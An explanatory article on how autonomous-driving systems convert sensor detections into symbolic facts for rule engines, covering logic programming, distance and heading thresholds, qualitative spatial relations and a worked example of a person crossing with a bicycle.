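# Symbolic scene representations for autonomous driving: how detections of road users become facts for a rule system

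## What happens between a sensor reading and a rule?

A symbolic scene representation describes the traffic around a self-driving car as a list of true-or-false statements, such as "a cyclist is ahead", "the cyclist is in this lane" and "the light is red". The car's perception software turns sensor data into numbers (positions, sizes, speeds, scores). Its planning software selects the car's next action, in some designs by applying written if-then rules, which need statements as input. Symbolic mapping converts the numbers from perception into these statements.

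### One cyclist, from sensor to decision

Suppose a cyclist is fourteen metres in front of the car and a little to the right. Engineers call the car itself the ego vehicle to distinguish it from other vehicles in the scene. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains what each of the three kinds of sensor on the company's robotaxis contributes. Lidar, which times reflected laser pulses, supplies the 3D geometry. Cameras read street signs and the colour of traffic lights. Radar measures speed and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust.

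A detector, usually a neural network, turns this data into detections, each describing one object at one moment. In the code of Vis4D, a software library for 3D vision, a detection consists of a position, a size, a rotation, a velocity, a class name and a confidence score. For the cyclist, that might mean a box 1.8 metres long, 14 metres ahead, moving at 4 metres per second, with the class "bicycle" and a score of 0.81. The score may not match how often the detector is right. The Vis4D code skips any detection that scores below a threshold, so if the threshold is 0.3 and the cyclist scores 0.29, later stages receive no trace of the cyclist.

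A tracker then links detections from successive moments that probably belong to the same object. The resulting track gives the cyclist an identity number and a steadier speed estimate. ROS, a software framework for robots, has a message format for such objects. It holds a length and a width, each with a quality number between 0 and 1; a classification with its own quality number; and an existence probability, which is the chance that the object is there at all. Traffic lights can be processed separately. In the open-source design of TIER IV, a Japanese self-driving company, road users go through detection, tracking and prediction, while lights go through detection and classification.

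Now the mapping. Wei and AbdAlmageed (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning*, turn each moving obstacle into one statement with eight slots: identity number, category, distance, speed, heading, relative position, an attribute and the time to collision. The cyclist might become:

```
object(17, bicycle, 14, 4, same_direction, front_right, with_rider, 2)
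```

If the ego vehicle is travelling at 11 metres per second and the cyclist at 4, the gap closes at 7 metres per second, which gives the 2 seconds at the end. None of the eight slots holds a confidence score or an existence probability, so the rule system doesn't receive any uncertainty the tracker recorded about the cyclist.

A large language model (LLM) takes in the statements for the current moment and proposes three to six rules, each with a recommended action, a target speed and a type of reason. A checker sends contradictory or badly formed rules back to the LLM until they pass. A logic solver then combines the proposals with fixed safety rules in a strict order of priority, with emergency avoidance first, then precaution, then legal compliance and efficiency. The solver outputs one action from a list of nine and one speed from a list of six, such as `final_decision(nudge_left, slow)`.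 A neural network and a simple physical model of a steered vehicle convert that pair of words back into numbers that describe a path for the next few seconds.

### Facts, rules and the rule engine

In the cyclist's line, `object` is a predicate, a named property or relation that is true or false of particular things. `in_lane(X)` is a simpler predicate. Replacing X with 17 and entering the result in the rule system as true gives the fact `in_lane(17)`. The vocabulary is the complete set of classes and predicates, and the system can only hold facts that the vocabulary can express. Without a term for horses, the system can at best record a horse as an unknown obstacle, provided the vocabulary has a term for that. A rule is an if-then statement over facts, and a rule engine is the program that finds the rules that apply and derives their conclusions.

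A tiny example comes from the *CLIPS User's Guide*. CLIPS, which began at NASA, is a language for expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge in the form of rules. In the example a mobile robot reaches a traffic light, and one rule covers red:

```
(defrule red-light
  (light red)
  =>
  (printout t "Stop" crlf))
```

The line above the arrow is a pattern, and the line below it is an action. The program's only other rule, `green-light`, has the same structure, but its pattern is `(light green)` and it prints "Go". Asserting a fact adds it to the engine's list of facts. If a user asserts `(light red)` and runs the program, it prints "Stop".

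Retracting a fact removes it from the list, which matters in traffic at least as much as asserting one. Suppose the light turns green and the perception software asserts `(light green)`. CLIPS prints "Go", but `(light red)` is still on the list because nobody removed it, and the two rules don't make the colours exclusive. Any further rule that requires a red light will still match. The mapping therefore has to retract old facts as well as assert new ones.

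If the light is yellow, the fact `(light yellow)` matches neither pattern, so the program prints nothing. A misspelt fact has the same effect, and the guide lists misspelling as a common reason why a rule doesn't fire when it should. In a car, this failure would produce no error message.

Most rules need several conditions. The next rule in the guide lets a robot on foot go only if `(status walking)` and `(walk-sign walk)` are both on the list. When there are many rules, several can match at once, and the engine needs an order for firing them. CLIPS offers seven strategies for this, but according to the guide, it is hard to call any of them better without knowing the application. Wei and AbdAlmageed's ranking, which puts emergencies first, addresses the same problem for driving.

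CLIPS uses forward chaining: it fires the rules that match the current facts, adds their conclusions to the facts, and repeats until no rules are left to fire. From `in_lane(17)` and a short distance, one rule might conclude `obstacle_ahead`, and another might then conclude `brake`. Goal-directed reasoning, or backward chaining, starts from a question and works back to the facts. To determine whether the car may move into the left lane, the engine finds rules with that conclusion, turns their conditions into new questions, and continues until it reaches facts or runs out of rules. Forward chaining suits a stream of sensor updates because each new fact triggers the rules that depend on it. Backward chaining checks only the rules and facts relevant to the question, and the sequence of questions also explains the answer.

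### When a fact is missing

Some rules depend on something not being there:

```
change_left :- not occupied(left_lane).
```

Nobody can list everything that is absent from a street, so logic programs usually adopt the closed-world assumption, which treats anything the program neither states nor derives as false. They do this through negation as failure, which the lecture notes *Negation* explain for Prolog, the best-known logic programming language. To prove "not A", Prolog first tries to prove A, and if that fails, it treats "not A" as proven.

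The notes illustrate this with a library, where a book is available if there is no record of a loan. That works because librarians record loans, but nobody keeps a similar record of what is on a street. `occupied(left_lane)` can be missing because the lane is empty or because a motorcycle in it scored 0.29, and the rule permits the lane change in both cases. *AUTO-DISCERN* (Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2021) describes a research system that at least makes this weakness visible, since its printed justifications contain the phrase "there is no evidence that".

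Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, called this inability to deal directly with incomplete information an important limitation of traditional logic programming. They added a second, explicit negation, which programmers now write with a minus sign:

```
change_left :- -occupied(left_lane).
```

This version allows the lane change only if the program has positively established that the lane is empty. The catch is that some part of the car has to establish it, by measuring free space for instance. With `not`, a missed motorcycle can end in a collision. With the minus sign, a missing free-space measurement costs a few seconds of waiting. (A wrong measurement is still dangerous, of course.)

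Both negations are available in answer set programming (ASP), a logic programming language with defaults and exceptions. Lifschitz (2008), in *What Is Answer Set Programming?*, describes it as a language whose rules look like Prolog's but whose computation borrows from satisfiability solvers, programs that search for true-or-false assignments meeting a set of conditions. Clingo, the solver that Wei and AbdAlmageed use, is an ASP solver. The review article *Answer Set Programming at a Glance* uses a lamp and a lightning strike to show how conclusions come and go as facts arrive. A driving version of its example needs two rules:

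```
go :- green, not blocked.
blocked :- pedestrian_near, not on_pavement.
```

Given only the fact `green`, the program yields `go`. If `pedestrian_near` is added, the program derives `blocked` and no longer yields `go`. Adding `on_pavement` as well restores `go`. The facts still need updating, but programmers don't have to write retractions for the conclusions because the solver recomputes them from the facts. The language appeals to people who work on driving because traffic rules have many exceptions, some of which have exceptions of their own.

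The "answer sets" in the name matter when rules depend on each other's failure, as in `go :- not wait` and `wait :- not go`. Neither rule can be applied first, because each depends on the other's result. Instead, a candidate set is tested, such as the one containing only `go`. The test removes every rule that requires the absence of something in the set, here the rule for `wait`, and derives what the remaining rules allow. If the result is exactly the candidate, it is an answer set. `go` alone passes and so does `wait` alone, but having both or neither fails. The program therefore has two consistent outcomes, and a further rule can exclude one of them, for example by forbidding `go` at a red light. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) uses answer sets to generate test drives. Facts encode the vehicles and the road, and each answer set is one feasible sequence of manoeuvres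 to run in a simulator.

### From highway expert systems to learned driving

In *An expert system for automated highway driving* (1990), Niehaus and Stengel wrote a driver's knowledge into a rule base for limited-access highways, added a backward-chaining engine, and tested the result in a traffic simulator. They assumed that sensors would report the surrounding traffic, the signs and the shape of the road. But simulations for *Probability-Based Decision Making for Automated Highway Driving* (1991) led them to conclude that uncertainty "can and must be taken into account", and in *Rule-based guidance for highway driving in the presence of uncertainty* (1994) they state that their earlier expert system had assumed error-free inputs.

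Real cars followed in the 2007 Urban Challenge, a race that the US defence research agency DARPA held on closed streets under California traffic rules. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes the winner, Carnegie Mellon's Boss. Its perception software produced a map of static obstacles, a list of moving vehicles and the car's own position relative to the road, and a behavioural layer applied the traffic rules in ordinary program code. At a junction with stop signs, Boss sorted the waiting cars by arrival time, after shifting the times by about half a second so that near-ties went to the car on the right. Whether a patch of road at a stop line was occupied effectively served as a fact for these rules. Caltech's entry, Alice, used a finite state machine, a program that is always in exactly one of a fixed set of states. *Situational reasoning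 for road driving in an urban environment* explains that Alice needed one because the car has to recognise which situation it is in before it can apply the right traffic rules.

Deep learning then took over perception and, gradually, much of planning. According to Waymo, the industry once ran separate modules for pedestrians, car tracking and traffic lights, and found them impossible to maintain at scale. Waymo's own system now relies on fewer, larger models. Some competitors use end-to-end driving, in which one trained model maps sensor data to a path or a control command. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov raises a serious objection to hand-picked facts, which is that nobody can list a sufficient set of variables for good driving: "There's a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer." Waymo's model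 therefore learns to represent each object as a set of numerical features without assigned meanings.

Even so, Waymo has kept explicit objects. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), its model outputs objects, semantic attributes and elements of the road map alongside the learned features, partly so that the car can check correctness and safety while it drives. A separate layer tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo calls that layer AI-based, so its example supports keeping objects explicit and leaves open whether logical rules should do the checking. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, because even the best models hallucinate and a car has no refresh button.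 (Thirumalai was talking about competitors.)

Engineers who want stated facts mostly want them for explanation. If the car brakes for object 17, a rule system can show which rule fired and on which facts, so an investigator can tell a bad rule from a false fact. Another reason is that traffic law already consists of written rules. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) encodes parts of the UK Highway Code as predicates. Written rules also lend themselves to verification. Karimi and Duggirala, whose 2020 work Kothawade and colleagues cite, coded rules from California's driver handbook in ASP to verify how self-driving cars behave at intersections. Such verification assumes the facts are correct, so a car can follow every verified rule and still hit a motorcycle if the mapping reports the motorcycle's lane as empty.

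## How do position, size, class, direction and motion become symbols?

A fact such as `in_lane(17)` comes from a test on measured numbers. The mapping subtracts one position from another, compares the difference with a cut-off, and asserts the fact if the comparison holds. The geometry is mostly simple, but it is harder to choose which coordinates to use, which part of the object to measure from, and where to put the cut-off. Because these choices vary, two systems can use the same word for quite different tests.

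Two published mappings specify most of these choices. *roadscene2vec* (Malawade, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes an open-source tool that turns driving video or simulator data into scene graphs, networks in which each node is an object and each labelled link is a relation between two objects. *Grounding Vision-Language Models in Driving Semantics* (Chouai, Okumus and Kugele, 2026) gives formulas and thresholds for 83 driving predicates, computed from annotated recordings, not from a live detector.

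### Position

A camera-based detector reports a box in pixels. In *Out of Sight But Not Out of Mind*, Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan (2019) pass such boxes to an ASP solver as facts like `box2d(trk_3, 660, 460, 134, 102)`, where the numbers give the box's position and size in the image. Pixel coordinates are useful for reasoning about visibility, because one object can hide another only where their boxes overlap. They are a poor guide to distance, since a nearby cyclist and a lorry 80 metres away can have overlapping boxes.

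Most driving rules need distances along the ground in metres. Lidar measures these directly. With a single camera, roadscene2vec estimates them by projecting the image onto a flat bird's-eye view, which assumes that the camera's angle to the road never changes. Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues built on the tool in *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) and report that its positions become unreliable whenever the car pitches on an uneven road. In a rough calculation for a camera 1.5 m above the road, a point 18 m ahead lies 4.8 degrees below the horizon. If the car pitches by one degree, the point's estimated distance becomes about 15 m or 23 m, depending on the direction of the pitch.

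The next step is to rotate the ground positions so that they are relative to the ego vehicle. If `dx` and `dy` are the object's offsets on a map and θ is the ego vehicle's heading, then:

```
ahead =  dx·cos θ + dy·sin θ
left  = -dx·sin θ + dy·cos θ
```

A negative value of `left` means that the object is on the right. This works well on a straight road. On a bend, "straight ahead" of the car soon points off the road, so many mappings instead use a lane frame, with one coordinate along the lane's centreline and one across it. A lane frame requires an accurate map and the car's position on it. *Towards Traffic Scene Description* (2021) derives relations between vehicles from the road network. It treats two vehicles as one behind the other if a chain of consecutive road segments connects them, and as side by side if the chain also contains exactly one step to an adjacent lane.

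Distance usually becomes a label through fixed ranges, which differ widely between vocabularies. By default, roadscene2vec has five labels with limits at 4, 7, 10, 16 and 25 feet. *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (2025) uses the same five numbers in metres. Ramdhan and colleagues report much longer ranges for roadscene2vec's labels than its defaults. The table shows the label an object 18 m away would receive under each scheme.

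| Scheme | "Near" | "Visible" | Label at 18 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malawade and colleagues, defaults | up to 4.9 m | up to 7.6 m | none |
| Chouai and colleagues | 2 to 5 m | no such label | none |
| *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* | 10 to 16 m | 16 to 25 m | visible |
| Ramdhan and colleagues, on roadscene2vec | 18 to 30 m | 30 to 60 m | near |

The rule "slow down if a cyclist is near" would therefore fire in only one of these four systems, and nobody could tell that from reading the rule.

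Lane facts vary just as much. roadscene2vec assumes three lanes everywhere and puts an object in the left or right lane if its sideways offset from the ego vehicle exceeds half a lane width. Someone standing on the pavement is then in the "right lane". Chouai and colleagues use map polygons instead. Their `inLane` is true if the object's centre lies inside the lane, and their `intersectsLane` is true if any part of its footprint does. They also assign each object one primary lane, but only if the evidence for it is clearly stronger than for any other. If two lanes fit almost equally well, the mapping asserts `hasAmbiguousMapMatch` and leaves the primary lane blank. Without that extra fact, a rule engine using the closed-world assumption would treat the blank as "in no lane".

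### Size and class

Size rarely appears as a separate fact. For example, Wei and AbdAlmageed's eight-slot statement has no slot for it. Size is mainly used within other tests, such as those for distance. *Explainable Scene Understanding with Qualitative Representations and Graph Neural Networks* (Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2025) derives "very close", "close", "far" and "very far" from the distance between the centres of two boxes. If a 12-metre bus is directly in front of a 4.5-metre car, a centre distance of 10 m leaves a gap of 1.75 m. Chouai and colleagues instead measure the gap between the footprints, so the bus would count as very near.

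An object's footprint can also change a lane fact. If someone pushes a 1.8 m long bicycle across the road and its centre is 0.75 m outside the lane, the front wheel is already about 14 cm inside. `inLane` is then false, but `intersectsLane` is true, and `intersectsLane` is the fact that matters for a car about to pass.

The class symbol is usually the label with the highest score. Scores of 0.62 for bicycle, 0.30 for pedestrian and 0.08 for anything else become `class(17, bicycle)`, which drops the other two scores. How much this matters depends on how good the scores were. The label then determines which tests apply. In Chouai and colleagues' framework, only motor vehicles can "follow" each other, and the test for one road user crossing in front of another doesn't apply to two pedestrians unless an engineer enables it. A single object can also get more than one label. Ramdhan and colleagues'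 detector reported one pickup truck as both a car and a truck, which put two objects on the list instead of one.

### Direction and motion

"Direction" can mean where an object is as seen from the car, or where it is going. To describe where an object is, roadscene2vec divides the circle around the car into eight sectors, such as front-left and left-front, and assigns one only to objects within its "near" distance. Chouai and colleagues use a corridor that widens with distance. An object more than 2 m ahead is in front if its sideways offset is at most 2.5 m plus 0.3 m for every metre of distance. At 18 m that allows 7.9 m on either side, so a vehicle two lanes over also counts as "in front". The predicate therefore works as a description but can't be used to test whether a vehicle is in the car's lane.

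The order of the arguments also differs between predicates. In this framework, `inFrontOf(ego, 17)` is true when object 17 is ahead of the ego vehicle, whereas `crossesInFrontOf(17, ego)` is true when object 17 crosses ahead of the ego vehicle. Someone who infers the order from the names alone will get one of them backwards.

Direction sectors become noisy at short range. A position error of 0.3 m shifts the bearing of an object 18 m away by one degree, and that of an object 1 m away by 17 degrees. *Human Activity Recognition based on Dynamic Spatio-Temporal Relations* (2020), which is about video of people and objects, drops the direction relation when two objects are close together.

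The mapping classifies an object's heading by the angle between its direction of travel and the ego vehicle's. Small angles become "same direction", angles near 180 degrees become "oncoming", and those in between become "crossing". Chouai and colleagues count 25 to 155 degrees as crossing. They derive no heading from velocity below 0.75 m/s, because the velocity of an almost stationary object points in a more or less random direction.

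Speed becomes a band such as stopped, walking pace or fast. Whether an object is approaching depends on the closing speed, the rate at which the distance between two objects shrinks. If Δp is the object's position relative to the car and Δv its relative velocity, then:

```
closing speed = -(Δp · Δv) / |Δp|
```

A positive closing speed gives `approaching` and a negative one `receding`. The closing speed also gives the time to collision, which many systems compare with a limit. *Information Coordination as a Bridge* (2026), for instance, suggests such a limit as its criterion for a potential collision risk.

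Time to collision is a weak test on its own. A car at 10 m/s has a time to collision of about 1.8 seconds with a person 18 m ahead, whether that person is stepping into the lane or standing still on the pavement. Distinguishing these cases requires predicting how close the paths will come. `hasConflictRiskWith`, the risk predicate of Chouai and colleagues, projects both road users forward at constant velocity and requires, among other things, that their footprints come within 0.5 m of each other in the next 2 or 3 seconds.

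Ramdhan and colleagues measured how much a crude mapping to symbols worsens search results. They searched 850 recorded drives of 15 seconds each for vehicles cutting in from the right, first with scene graphs made from video alone. In those graphs, every car has three lanes around it and every object has the same heading. The F1 score, which combines missed and false detections and is 1 at best, was 0.327. Most of the improvement came from adding each object's measured position, velocity and heading, which raised the score to 0.813. Adding map data raised it to 0.855. Part of the total gain arose because the added data came from the same annotations as the correct answers used for scoring.

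### Relations that need no cut-off

All of these labels depend on somebody's choice of a number. Researchers in qualitative spatial reasoning took another route and compared the end points of objects with each other, so that no distance has to be selected. The basis is Allen's interval algebra, which James Allen devised for periods of time. It lists every way in which two intervals A and B can lie on a line:

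| A to B | Condition | B to A |
|---|---|---|
| before | A ends before B starts | after |
| meets | A ends exactly where B starts | met by |
| overlaps | A starts first and ends inside B | overlapped by |
| starts | both start together, A ends first | started by |
| during | A starts later and ends earlier than B | contains |
| finishes | both end together, A starts later | finished by |
| equal | both start and end together | equal |

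Cohn (2012) describes these thirteen relations as jointly exhaustive and pairwise disjoint, meaning that exactly one holds for any pair. A mapping based on them therefore gives every pair exactly one label.

The rectangle algebra applies Allen's relations once along each axis, which gives 13 × 13 = 169 relations between two boxes. For example, an ego vehicle is 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, and a person is pushing a bicycle into the road from the right. The x axis runs forwards from the front bumper, and the y axis runs to the left from the lane centre.

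| | x (m) | y (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle | -4.5 to 0 | -0.9 to 0.9 |
| Person and bicycle | 17.5 to 18.5 | -3.4 to -1.6 |

Along x, the ego vehicle's interval ends before the person's starts, so the relation is "before". Along y, it starts after the person's has ended, so the relation is "after". The pair (before, after) means that the person is ahead and to the right. Half a second later, with the person moving at 1.5 m/s, their y interval runs from -2.65 to -0.85, and the relation is (before, overlapped by). The person has entered the strip of road that the car is about to drive over, and the algebra represents this change without any threshold.

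The region connection calculus, in its common form RCC8, describes only contact and containment, not direction. Two regions can be disconnected, touch from outside, partly overlap or coincide (*Proceedings of the 2nd Symposium on Problem-solving, Creativity and Spatial Reasoning*, 2019). The first can also lie inside the second, with or without touching its border, and the converses of these two cases bring the total to eight relations. For boxes parallel to the axes, the RCC8 relation follows from the rectangle algebra. If either axis gives "before" or "after", the boxes are disconnected. If the person's box is "during" the lane's along both axes, the person is entirely inside the lane. Cohn, Renz and Sridhar (2012) point out in *Thinking Inside the Box* that this inference fails for boxes at an angle, which limits its use in traffic.

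The more serious weakness is that (before, after) is true at 18 cm, 18 m and 180 m, so a person can approach for a long time without any change in the relation. Cohn and colleagues therefore compare size and distance between one video frame and the next, which lets the representation express "moving closer". The representation still contains no distances in metres, which a rule would need for a comparison with the stopping distance. *Towards Trustworthy Automated Driving through Qualitative Scene Understanding and Explanations* (2024) presents such relations as a layer parallel to the numerical scene rather than a replacement for it, and that seems the right way to use them in a car.

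Noise affects the calculi too. Measured edges almost never coincide exactly, so "meets" and "starts" need a tolerance, which is another threshold. Near the boundary between two relations, the result can also switch back and forth from frame to frame. Sridhar, Cohn and Hogg (2011), in *From Video to RCC8*, call this "jitter" and reduce it with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model used to find the most plausible sequence of states behind noisy observations.

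### Where to put a threshold, and how to stop it flickering

Words like "near", "fast" and "big" have borderline cases in ordinary language, as D'Odorico (2013) discusses in a doctoral thesis on vague spatial concepts. So there is no single correct cut-off for "near", but some cut-offs suit a given purpose better than others. A fixed distance is a bad cut-off for braking because stopping distance increases with speed. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 5 m to stop from 5 m/s, 13 m from 10 m/s and 43 m from 20 m/s. A limit of 15 m would be overcautious at 5 m/s and too short at 20 m/s.

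The alternative is a threshold that grows with the ego vehicle's speed. *CC-SGG* (2023) labels a distance "safe" or "unsafe" according to the typical stopping distances in the UK's Highway Code. Chouai and colleagues take their thresholds from UN Regulation No. 157, the international rules for automated lane keeping. The regulation sets a minimum time gap to the vehicle in front, which rises from 1.0 s at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 s at 60 km/h. At 10 m/s (36 km/h) the gap is 1.36 s, or 13.6 m. This is close to the 13 m stopping distance, but a following distance, unlike a stopping distance, assumes that the vehicle ahead is also moving and can't stop instantly.

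A fact defined by a single cut-off flickers when the measurement hovers around it. If `near(17)` is true below 15 m and successive readings are 15.2, 14.8, 15.1, 14.9 and 15.3 m, the fact changes four times in five frames, and every rule that uses it switches on and off. Hysteresis prevents this by using different thresholds for asserting and retracting the fact. If the mapping asserts `near(17)` below 15 m and retracts it only above 17 m, the same readings produce one assertion and no retraction. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves more generally that a hysteresis band guarantees a minimum time between switches. The mapping must store the fact's previous value, because the fact keeps that value between 15 m and 17 m.

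Counting frames has a similar effect. In *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation for Pedestrian Navigation* (2025), a warning starts only after a minimum number of consecutive frames with a predicted collision, and stops only after a minimum number without one. This improved all three methods tested. The gain was small on real camera data without annotations, where noisy depth estimates made the tracker split and swap objects.

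At 10 m/s and ten frames per second, a vehicle travels another metre for every frame the system waits before asserting a fact. For a fact that triggers braking, it makes sense to assert quickly and retract slowly, even though the vehicle will sometimes slow unnecessarily.

### A person with a bicycle, worked through

The ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s in the middle of a lane 3.5 m wide. A person with a bicycle is 18 m ahead and 2.5 m to the right of the lane centre, moving left at 1.5 m/s. The person's heading is 80 degrees to the left of the ego vehicle's, almost straight across the road. We treat the person as a point to keep the arithmetic short. The class scores, as above, are 0.62 for bicycle, 0.30 for pedestrian and 0.08 for other.

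| Measurement | Test | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| bicycle 0.62 | highest score | `class(17, bicycle)` |
| 18 m forwards | greater than zero | `ahead(17)` |
| 2.5 m to the right | more than 1.75 m, half the lane width | `right_of_lane(17)` |
| 80 degrees | between 25 and 155 degrees | `crossing(17)` |
| 1.5 m/s | between 0.5 and 2.5 m/s | `walking_pace(17)` |
| distance shrinking | closing speed above zero | `approaching(17)` |

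These facts don't show whether the car and the person will collide. To predict that, the mapping has to work out when the person will be in the lane and when the car will get there. The person is moving across the road at 1.5 × sin 80° = 1.48 m/s and along it, away from the car, at 1.5 × cos 80° = 0.26 m/s.

```
person enters the lane:  (2.5 - 1.75) / 1.48 = 0.5 s
person leaves the lane:  (2.5 + 1.75) / 1.48 = 2.9 s
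car reaches the person:  18 / (10 - 0.26)    = 1.8 s
```

The car arrives while the person is in the lane, and at that moment the person is only about 20 cm from its centre. A rule can now draw the conclusion:

```
conflict(X) :- enters(X,A), leaves(X,B), car_arrives(X,T), A <= T, T <= B.
```

Clingo calculates with whole numbers, so the times would be in tenths of a second, as in `enters(17,5)`, `leaves(17,29)` and `car_arrives(17,18)`. Rounding to whole seconds would lose much of the detail.

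The car can still stop in time. It travels 5 m during the reaction time of 0.5 s and another 10² / (2 × 6) = 8.3 m while braking from 10 m/s at 6 m/s². The total is 13.3 m, which leaves 4.7 m to spare, or a little under half a second of driving. The planner has to receive the conflict within that time. The predicted fact is therefore more useful than `in_lane(17)`, which becomes true only at 0.5 s, when the gap is down to about 13 m and there is no margin left.

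The published predicates work less well on this scene than their names suggest. `crossesInFrontOf` extends each path by 10 m and checks whether the two lines intersect. Here the crossing point is 18.4 m from the car, so the fact is false, and the range condition can't be met until the car is 10 m away and can no longer stop. The predicate also requires the person to reach the crossing point at least 0.25 s before the car. The person would arrive only 0.15 s before it, so the fact never becomes true.

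Chouai and colleagues defined the predicate this way to describe who crosses ahead of whom. They compared ranges of 5, 10 and 15 m on separate scenarios, and reached F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.92 against human labels on two datasets. For danger, they have `hasConflictRiskWith`. But under one of its safety criteria, which comes from Regulation No. 157, a collision is imminent when avoiding it requires braking of at least 5 m/s². Ignoring reaction time, stopping within 18 m requires 2.8 m/s², and the required braking reaches 5 m/s² only at 10 m. A predicate can therefore agree with human judgement or with a regulation and still become true too late to be the only trigger for braking.

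A single wrong fact can hide the conflict. If the mapping discards the measured heading and records "moves along the road", perhaps because the label is "bicycle" and bicycles usually do, the speed across the road becomes zero. The person's predicted path then stays 2.5 m from the lane centre, which is 0.75 m outside the lane. With no entry time there is no `conflict(17)`, and the car drives on at 10 m/s even though every rule has worked correctly. Predicting a path from the assumed habits of a class also played a part in the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

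Coarse headings are much less harmful than wrong ones. If the mapping rounds 80 degrees to "left" and the planner treats that as 90, the person is predicted to be in the lane from 0.5 to 2.8 s. With "front-left", treated as 45 degrees, the interval is 0.7 to 4.0 s. The car arrives at 2.0 s, so the conflict is found in both cases. It would be missed if a default set the sideways movement to zero, and such defaults exist. The original roadscene2vec assumes the same heading for every object. Where the map gives a clear lane direction, Chouai and colleagues store a travel direction derived from motion only if it is within about 34 degrees of the lane's. This check removes noise from the tracks of cars, but a person crossing a lane at 80 degrees would fail it. `crossesInFrontOf` avoids the problem by using the current heading.

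### Can a logic do without the bins?

Wang, Xu and Ji (2025), in *Traffic Scenario Logic*, object to mappings that divide the road into cells or segments. Such mappings give two vehicles in the same cell the same position even if one is ahead of the other, and they distinguish between empty cells when the difference seldom matters. Their logic instead records which lanes each vehicle occupies and whether it is ahead of, behind or level with each other vehicle on the same road. "Level" ("cover" in the paper) means that the two vehicles overlap lengthwise, so the scheme in effect merges Allen's thirteen relations into three.

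The logic also has rules for how a scene can change. A vehicle that is ahead of another must be level with it before it can be behind it, and it can enter or leave only one lane at a time. Wang and colleagues use these rules with an ASP-based solver to generate every possible course of events from a starting scene, such as the different ways one car can overtake another. This is an advantage for test scenarios because one symbolic scenario represents all the distances and speeds that fit it.

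Traffic Scenario Logic avoids cells but still doesn't preserve the geometry. It stores no measurements in metres, and its steps have an order but no duration, so it can't express that the car arrives at 1.8 s and the person leaves the lane at 2.9 s. Multi-Lane Spatial Logic, an older related logic, keeps each vehicle's position, speed and acceleration in its snapshots of traffic, though it was first developed for one-way motorways. Traffic Scenario Logic also can't represent the person with the bicycle, because it covers only traffic without pedestrians. Wang and colleagues leave adding them to future work.

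## Who decides what the car can state as a fact?

Wang and colleagues left pedestrians out of Traffic Scenario Logic, so nobody can write a pedestrian rule in it. Every rule system is limited by its vocabulary in this way. Suppose the law tells drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing lights, but the vocabulary has only the class `bus` and no term for school buses or their lights. Engineers can drop the rule, which endangers children, or apply it to all buses, which makes the car stop behind every city bus even when its hazard lights are off.

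Someone has to choose in advance which terms the car can use to state facts. Engineers take them from traffic law, from an ontology (a formal definition of classes and the relations between them) or from the labels in a training dataset. These sources often differ, because legislators name things that change a driver's duties, while datasets contain whatever annotators could label in large numbers. Some engineers now have a language model write rules using whatever terms already exist.

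### Working back from an overtaking manoeuvre

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built an early vocabulary from the law and from an analysis of what drivers check. *Implementing a Rule-based System to Represent Decision Criteria for On-Road Autonomous Navigation* (Zimmerman, Schlenoff and Balakirsky, 2004) describes the resulting rule base, written in CLIPS. A separate planner selects the actions by searching for the sequence with the lowest total penalty. The rule base supplies the penalties, such as those for running a stop sign or getting too close to another vehicle. The planner can request thousands of penalties for one plan, so the rules have to run fast.

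The main example is overtaking. Its top rule, `conditions-good-to-pass`, depends on five others, which check whether overtaking is legal, whether the weather, road and vehicle allow it, what is in front, what is behind, and whether oncoming traffic leaves enough room. The legal check alone needs terms for lane markings, tunnels, intersections, no-passing signs, school buses, construction zones, railways, bridges and tollbooths. Every term is easy to justify because a rule uses it, but an object that nobody thought of while analysing the manoeuvre has no term.

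An earlier version stored each type of fact separately, with its own set of rules. The 2004 version puts signs, intersections, bridges and much else under one parent class, `object-of-interest`, which covers anything that may affect the vehicle's behaviour. A rule written for the parent class applies to all its members, and CLIPS selects the appropriate action for the specific type.

Before the rules run, a filter removes every object outside a "sphere of influence" around the vehicle:

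```
radius = K × (V² + 20) / 2
```

V is the vehicle's speed and K is a constant for the type of vehicle. The example radii are 10 m at rest and 623 m at 35 km/h, which correspond to K = 1 with V in km/h. Zimmerman and colleagues call the formula arbitrary and say they only wanted to show the radius growing with speed. They expected the filter to reduce the load on the rule engine but hadn't finished timing it.

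The numbers are still worth checking, because a filter like this determines which facts exist. With the reaction time and braking used in the previous section, a car stops from 35 km/h in about 13 m, so 623 m is far more than it needs. The radius at rest, however, is dangerously small. If a car is waiting to pull out of a side road while another vehicle approaches at 50 km/h, the rules have no fact about that vehicle until it is 10 m away, which it covers in 0.7 seconds. Until then, the rules treat the road as clear under the closed-world assumption. A filter based on when each object could reach the car would avoid this.

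Each condition also has a certainty between 0 and 1 and a weight for the risk involved, which are multiplied to give a risk index. An intersection with a weight of 30 and a certainty of 0.8 gets an index of 24, which the system can adjust for context, such as a lane change or a tollbooth. If the indices of all the legal conditions stay below the vehicle's threshold, the engine asserts `legal-to-pass` with a combined index. Engineers can make the vehicle more or less aggressive by changing the threshold. The top rule merges the indices of its five parts into one cost for the planner.

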